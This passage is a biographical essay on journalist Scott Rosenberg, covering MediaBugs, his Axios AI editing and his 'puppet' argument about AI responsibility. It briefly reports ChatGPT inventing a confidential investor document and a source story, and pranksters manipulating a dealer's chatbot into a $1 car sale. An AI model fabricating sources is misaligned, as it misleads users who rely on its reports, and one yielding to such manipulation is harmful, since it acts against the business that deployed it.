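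A Pew Research Center survey that September found that 63 percent of Americans thought news stories were often inaccurate, up from 53 percent in 2007. Journalists blamed partisanship, cable television and a general loss of trust in institutions. Rosenberg suggested that the public might be right. He cited studies collected by the press critic Craig Silverman, in which 41 to 60 percent of stories contained errors and newspapers corrected very few of them.

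MediaBugs opened to the public in April 2010, at first covering only news outlets in the San Francisco Bay Area. A reader filled in a form describing the error, and the report appeared on the site, where other people could add information or comment. MediaBugs then contacted the outlet and tried to start a discussion between the journalists and the reader. A public log showed whether the outlet had responded or corrected the story, or whether the reader had withdrawn the report. The staff did not rule on who was right, and they closed a case as unresolved if two months passed without agreement.

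The first two corrections were small. The East Bay Express had given the wrong location for a theater event, and the technology site TechCrunch had named the wrong police department. Rosenberg wrote in *MediaBugs Helps Correct Errors Ignored in Comments* (2010) that readers had already pointed out both mistakes in the outlets' own comments.

A more serious case involved John Walker Lindh, an American who had fought for the Taliban. The New York Times wrongly reported in 2002 that he had pleaded guilty to providing services to a terrorist organization. A public radio host in San Francisco, with the clipping in hand, argued the point on the air with Lindh's father. The station apologized on the air the next day, but the Times corrected its story only after the father filed a report with MediaBugs, according to Poynter (2011).

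Just before the November 2010 election, The Wall Street Journal reported that senior Democrats were calling on President Obama to replace his closest advisers. A MediaBugs user pointed out that none of the eight people quoted in the story had said so. MediaBugs contacted the paper five times in a week without getting an answer. An assistant managing editor eventually called the story "solid and complete", and MediaBugs closed the case as unresolved. Rosenberg argued in *The White House shakeup that wasn't* (2011) that even the unresolved case left a useful public record of the disagreement.

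The staff also checked how easily readers could report errors directly to news outlets. MediaShift (2010) reported that three quarters of 28 Bay Area outlets had no link for this on their home or article pages. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a later national survey found that 21 of 35 leading newspaper sites gave readers an explicit way to report errors, though it was often not easy to find, and that Fox News's website had nothing about corrections.

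Few newsrooms adopted the service, so in October 2010 Rosenberg opened it to reports of errors in news from anywhere in the country. The next month he and Silverman started the Report an Error Alliance, which asked publishers only to put an error-reporting button on every story. An editor at a leading national newspaper told him that seven out of ten messages would be general complaints that the staff would still have to answer. Rosenberg replied that a separate button would make specific reports easier to find than in a long comment thread.

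He also wanted news sites to show readers every earlier version of a story. The New York Times had silently corrected the title of a book by Joan Walsh, Salon's departing editor, from *Indecisive* to *Indivisible*. He thought journalists who could change a published story without a trace would eventually use that ability to hide a serious mistake.

Readers had filed 162 reports by March 2012, about seven a month, according to the Knight Foundation's *Interim Review* (2012). Monthly visitors had fallen from nearly 3,000 to fewer than 1,000. The most prominent outlets using the service were a local newspaper in Oregon and a student paper in British Columbia. The alliance did slightly better, with nine members, including the Washington Post and the Toronto Star.

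The reviewers gave four reasons. Editors did not see corrections as urgent and did not want an outside site between them and their readers. It was hard to persuade many separate publishers to rely on one central site. Finally, going national had left Rosenberg less time for the patient personal contact that might have won over a few important newsrooms.

Rosenberg told Nieman Lab for *What we know now* (2012) that he had expected newsrooms to be the main obstacle. He still thought the approach could work, especially with newer online publishers, and called the problem social rather than technical. But readers do not seem to have been very interested either. Hardly anyone filed a report, even though anyone could do so whether or not an outlet had joined. More people might have if they had seen a link beside the story.

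### Grist and the new Wordyard

In September 2011 Rosenberg became executive editor of the nonprofit Grist, and traveled to Seattle from the Bay Area for the job. He left the post in 2014 but continued to edit stories for Grist part-time.

Rosenberg relaunched Wordyard in May 2014 with a new subject, "being ourselves in the post-social world". While researching *Say Everything*, he had noticed that people wanted contradictory things from blogs, both to show their real selves and to try out new ones. He thought both aims were legitimate, and planned to write about them along with life after Facebook.

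The relaunch was also another attempt at the one-person publication he had given up in 1995. In *Wordyard Project nuts and bolts* (2014) he ruled out advertising, which he blamed for most of what irritated people about the Web. He wrote that publishers treated readers as customers while working for the advertisers who paid to reach them. He hoped that enough readers would eventually pay a small annual fee instead.

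He never got as far as asking them. By autumn he felt he was repeating himself, and stopped. In early 2016 he tried again, posting a daily link and quotation on the same theme and emailing them once a week to a list of 75 people. He suspended that project in May.

### Backchannel, NewCo and early writing on AI

In late 2014 Rosenberg began writing for Backchannel, a technology magazine that Levy had started on the publishing platform Medium. His early articles covered corporate programming languages and the blockchain, the shared record of transactions behind Bitcoin. Although he had told writers to own their sites, he said he wrote on Medium for the colleagues, the income and an audience at least ten times the size of Wordyard's. From August 2016 he also wrote a weekday newsletter about businesses with a social mission for NewCo, John Battelle's company. He returned to Backchannel, by then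 part of Wired, and worked there as an editor from July to November 2017.

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject for him in these years. In April 2016 he posted extracts from a Motherboard article about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had begun producing racist messages on Twitter. The independent bot makers it quoted said developers had to think through everything a bot might say, and every way people might misuse it, before releasing it. On 1 November 2017 Backchannel published *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still Waiting For Its Ethics Transplant*, his interview with Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects.

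Rosenberg's main concern about chatbots was whom they would work for. At Botness, a chatbot conference in June 2016, the organizers asked him on the spot to give a short talk, and he chose the fiduciary responsibilities of bots as his topic. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to put a client's interests first. He recalled in *Fall 2016 update* (2016) that people had once imagined "intelligent agents" as programs that would act for their users. The new chatbots mostly represented someone else, usually a large company.

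This was the same conflict of interest he had found in advertising, and it existed however clever the bots were. A bot that understood its user better could provide better service, but it could also sell more effectively. In an October 2017 Backchannel column about the voice assistants from Google, Amazon and Apple, he warned readers to choose carefully because an assistant would be hard to get rid of. Three years earlier, he had found it reassuring that people could always leave Twitter.

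## Axios and generative AI, 2018 to 2026

Rosenberg joined Axios as technology editor in March 2018 and largely gave up his blog. Most of what he published over the next seven years appeared on Axios. By September 2022 he was managing editor for technology, in charge of a small team split between Washington and Silicon Valley.

### Editor and writer

Axios articles are short, and most consist of bullet points under labels such as "Why it matters". Each newsletter opens with its word count and reading time. Rosenberg edited Login, the company's technology newsletter, including the May 2023 issue that led with Axios' *Zero chance for global AI regulation* (2023). By that December, he and his colleague Megan Morrone were editing AI+, a newsletter about artificial intelligence, and he was still editing it in September 2025. By his own count, he also wrote more than 600 articles for Axios, or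 about three every two weeks.

Many items in Axios' newsletters carry no byline, so a skeptical piece in AI+ may not be Rosenberg's. *AI's Achilles heel* (2024), for example, is about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. It argued that these are a basic part of the technology because a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, only calculates a likely way to continue a piece of text. Axios credited Rosenberg and Morrone with editing that issue of the newsletter but named no writer.

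Another unsigned item, Axios' *AI's great brain-rot experiment* (2025), led an issue that he and Morrone hosted the following July. The writer concluded that nobody had trustworthy data yet on how chatbots affect thinking. The main example was a small MIT study that had found less brain activity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. Axios used "brain rot" in its headline, although the researchers had urged journalists to avoid the term.

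### People as the judges

In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Axios asked its specialists what AI could and could not do. In Axios' *Demystifying AI*, Rosenberg expected AI programs to become astonishingly better at suggesting possibilities, such as videos to watch, and at extending patterns, such as the next thing to say in a chat. But he said people would decide which possibility was best and which pattern was useful for the foreseeable future. In that sense, he said, AI would always be a tool, although it could work independently enough that people might understandably think it was autonomous.

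Rosenberg was right about the patterns, as ChatGPT soon showed. But his reason doesn't fully support his conclusion, because a forecast about the foreseeable future can't establish what AI will always be. If AI is a tool because people make the judgments, it stops being a tool wherever people let it make those judgments for them.

Rosenberg also said that the machine-learning systems of the time could not become sentient, because they had no bodies or senses from which to form a sense of self in time and place. Mitch Kapor had taken a similar position in his bet with Ray Kurzweil. Rosenberg allowed that this might change, but said nobody knew how to make a sentient machine or had a good theory of how to do it. He wanted a long conversation about whether it was a good idea before anyone tried.

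### The puppet argument

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Rosenberg and Dan Primack contributed to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (2023), which explained Microsoft's stake in the company and Altman's calls for regulation. An unsigned Axios analysis, *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023), traced the dispute to a rift between researchers who believed deeply in AI's powers and risks and the investors and entrepreneurs who were funding and selling it.

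A month later, in *AI's colossal puppet show*, Rosenberg (2023) asked readers to make a New Year's resolution to stop saying "AI did this" or "AI made that". He argued that AI is software people invented, with only the goals and capabilities people give it. He suggested picturing it as a big puppet instead of a robot. He thought the wording mattered because the more independence people ascribe to the software, the more easily those who design and direct it can avoid responsibility for its errors.

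Rosenberg took his example from Facebook, where AI-generated pictures of wooden dogs carved with chainsaws were spreading, as Jason Koebler of 404 Media had reported. Rosenberg said that in every instance somebody was using AI to fill Facebook with junk, rather than AI doing it on its own, and that political campaigns could use the same method in the 2024 elections.

Rosenberg considered it inevitable that people would be tempted to credit a chatbot with a mind, since they see faces and personalities wherever there is a hint of one. This tendency is called the Eliza effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist and led users to confide in it. ChatGPT imitated people much more convincingly, and millions could use it for free. He added that the illusion suited the companies, because users charmed by a chatbot's clever answers are less likely to ask why its makers can't explain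 how it arrived at them.

Rosenberg acknowledged that his argument resembled the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do, and wrote that AI doesn't tell lies but people use AI to tell them. Opponents of gun control use the slogan to argue against restrictions, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that both technologies speed up harm that people are already inclined to do, so society has a legitimate interest in limiting it. He thought people tend to see AI, unlike guns, as autonomous.

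He also conceded that the puppet's strings are not always visible, and that even developers can't always find the connection between their intentions and a program's behavior. This weakens the comparison more than he acknowledged, because a puppeteer pulls each string on purpose, and a developer who can't find the strings doesn't have that kind of control. The same newsletter ended with the example of pranksters who had persuaded a ChatGPT-based bot on a California car dealer's website to sell them a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, a result they wanted but the dealer who had installed the bot did not.

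Hallucinations are an even worse fit. The 3 July 2025 issue of AI+, which Rosenberg hosted alone, led with a colleague's article, *The IPO deck of ChatGPT's dreams*. The colleague had asked ChatGPT for background on a planned stock offering by Wealthfront, an investment company. ChatGPT produced figures from an internal investor presentation and, when asked about the source, a story about an investor who had shared the 35-page document in confidence. Axios could not verify that the document existed, and ChatGPT's reply to further questions described the account as "pure conjecture". Nobody had used AI to lie, since the reporter only wanted accurate information.

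But the example doesn't undermine Rosenberg's point about responsibility. A company that knows its product makes things up can be responsible for the results even if it didn't intend them, just as a carmaker is responsible for brakes that fail. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues similarly that attributing agency to ChatGPT may shift blame away from its programmers and users. Neither argument depends on developers controlling everything the software does.

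### Doomers and accelerationists

In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column collected what prominent people in AI had said about its future. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Marc Andreessen, the Netscape co-founder and by then a leading technology investor, promoted "effective accelerationism", the view that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and without limits.

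In the column, Rosenberg wrote that both sides believed AI was enormously powerful, and that they were probably right. He added that the belief was also self-serving, because it made their own work seem all-important.

That is a good reason to check such claims carefully, but it can't show that they are false, since people often benefit from believing true things. The remark also fits some people in the column better than others. Geoffrey Hinton, one of Google's AI leaders for ten years, was warning that the technology he had helped create could control and obliterate humanity.

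A similar argument appeared in September 2025, again without a byline, in an AI+ issue that Rosenberg edited. Axios' *A guide to AI's many dazzling futures* (2025) rated manifestos by industry leaders on a "utopia meter", giving Andreessen's and Altman's five out of five and Amodei's three. The writer suggested that an industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars may have no choice but to promise paradise. The need for money explains the promises better than the warnings of extinction, which are not an obvious way to attract investors.

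In September 2026, a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon helped turn the risk of human extinction from AI into a question for lawmakers and millions of ordinary people, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, said that developers believed their technology could cause extinction, possibly within the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Curi, Mills and Fried, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

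Rosenberg's remark could account for that last observation, because senior people have the most invested in the importance of their work. It is harder to apply to Coxon, who was giving up a job at the center of the field. It fits the companies only partly, because Curi and colleagues reported that they were practically begging for regulation or a global pause while continuing to build at full speed.

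### Leaving Axios

Rosenberg had left before that debate. He announced his departure in December 2025, in his first Wordyard post in eight years, citing exhaustion and a desire to step back from the grind of daily technology news. Axios's author page still listed him as managing editor in February 2026 (Axios, 2026). In August, the company hired Bradley Olson of the Wall Street Journal to run its AI and technology coverage (Roush, 2026, *Axios hires Olson as ME for AI and technology coverage*).

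By then Rosenberg was putting most of his creative energy into Our Web, which will cover the Web's history one site at a time, chronologically but with digressions. He borrowed the structure from Andrew Hickey's podcast *A History of Rock Music in 500 Songs*, but has not settled on a number of sites. He hoped to launch it early in 2026. By August he had not announced a launch on his blog, and he still described it on his About page as something he was working on.

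### An archive in an hour and twenty minutes

In his next blog post, on 24 July 2026, Rosenberg wrote that he had largely been a skeptic about generative AI since ChatGPT appeared. He complained that the industry was always two years away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, and from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He compared these forecasts to Elon Musk's promises. But he did not want his skepticism to blind him to real advances, by which he meant everyday accomplishments rather than benchmark scores, and he described one in the post.

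Rosenberg wanted copies of his Axios articles on his own computer. The company's author page showed only five at a time, and he was daunted by the prospect of saving more than 600 by hand. In 2023 he began asking ChatGPT to do it, and later tried Claude and other tools, but for a long time they failed badly. Eventually they could write suitable code, but he would have had to set up a programming environment and manage the debugging himself. He had wanted to save effort, so he gave up for a while.

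Then the technology journalist Casey Newton and others recommended Glaze, a tool that makes Mac applications from a user's instructions. Glaze produced a first version in 20 minutes, but it was useless. For example, it had found the address of every article but none of the text. Rosenberg described the faults, and Glaze fixed them one by one. After about an hour of this, he had his archive, at no cost, and an application he could share with former colleagues.

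Rosenberg was excited by the result, which he thought confirmed a prediction by Newton and the writer Paul Ford that people would soon have plenty of software made just for them. This was one person's experience with a fairly simple program, and it doesn't contradict Rosenberg's Law, because programs that collect Web pages are nothing new. It also supports what he had said in 2022, since he chose the task, tested each version and decided when it worked. But he titled the post "Glaze builds an archive" and called the tool's debugging smart, a way of talking he had asked readers in 2023 to give up.

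Rosenberg also worried that an AI company could use a program like the one he had made to copy Axios' articles and train a model on them without asking. He believed that authors should be able to archive their own work, but he couldn't say exactly where reading pages ends and bulk copying begins, since every Web browser also fetches pages for a reader. People had done such copying before, but it no longer took any expertise. He expected that for every hour the new applications saved, people would need many more to work out questions of ownership, payment and authorship.

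Rosenberg's own case is less simple than he suggested, because under American copyright law an employer usually owns what its staff write on the job. He would have to argue that, as the author, he had a right to keep copies.

### Later evidence

The joke about forecasts that are always two years off was already a little unfair, because some forecasters had named a date and kept to it. Kurzweil has stuck to 2029 since his 2002 bet with Kapor. In June 2024, an AI+ issue that Rosenberg edited summarized an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

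Two weeks after Rosenberg's post, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading developers believed machines had begun to speed up their own evolution, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

The developers' claim came from the same industry whose forecasts Rosenberg had mocked, but they were describing the present, so his joke about yet another date two years away doesn't rebut it.

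His joke works better for AGI, because nobody has agreed on what would count, so a company can announce its arrival whenever it likes. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcoming reporters to "the AGI era" at a briefing before the launch of the company's Astra model. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

His 2022 claim that people would remain the judges of which possibility was best had begun to look doubtful before he left Axios. The AI+ issue that he and Morrone hosted on 2 July 2025 included a survey of 1,342 American managers by Resume Builder, a careers website. Of the managers who used AI at work, 94 percent said they looked to it for decisions about their direct reports, and 20 percent of managers said they let it decide without human input. Axios cautioned that the data did not show exactly how managers were using AI. Rosenberg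 could fairly say that the managers who let AI decide had chosen to do so and could take the decision back, but until they did, they were not making the judgment themselves.

The puppet argument is mainly about human responsibility, which doesn't depend on who does the judging or how capable a system is. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, whom the programmer Simon Willison quoted in 2026, defended a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. They argued that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, and that Google would be liable if it had hired people to write the same summaries. Employers are responsible for their employees' work even though employees have minds and goals of their own.
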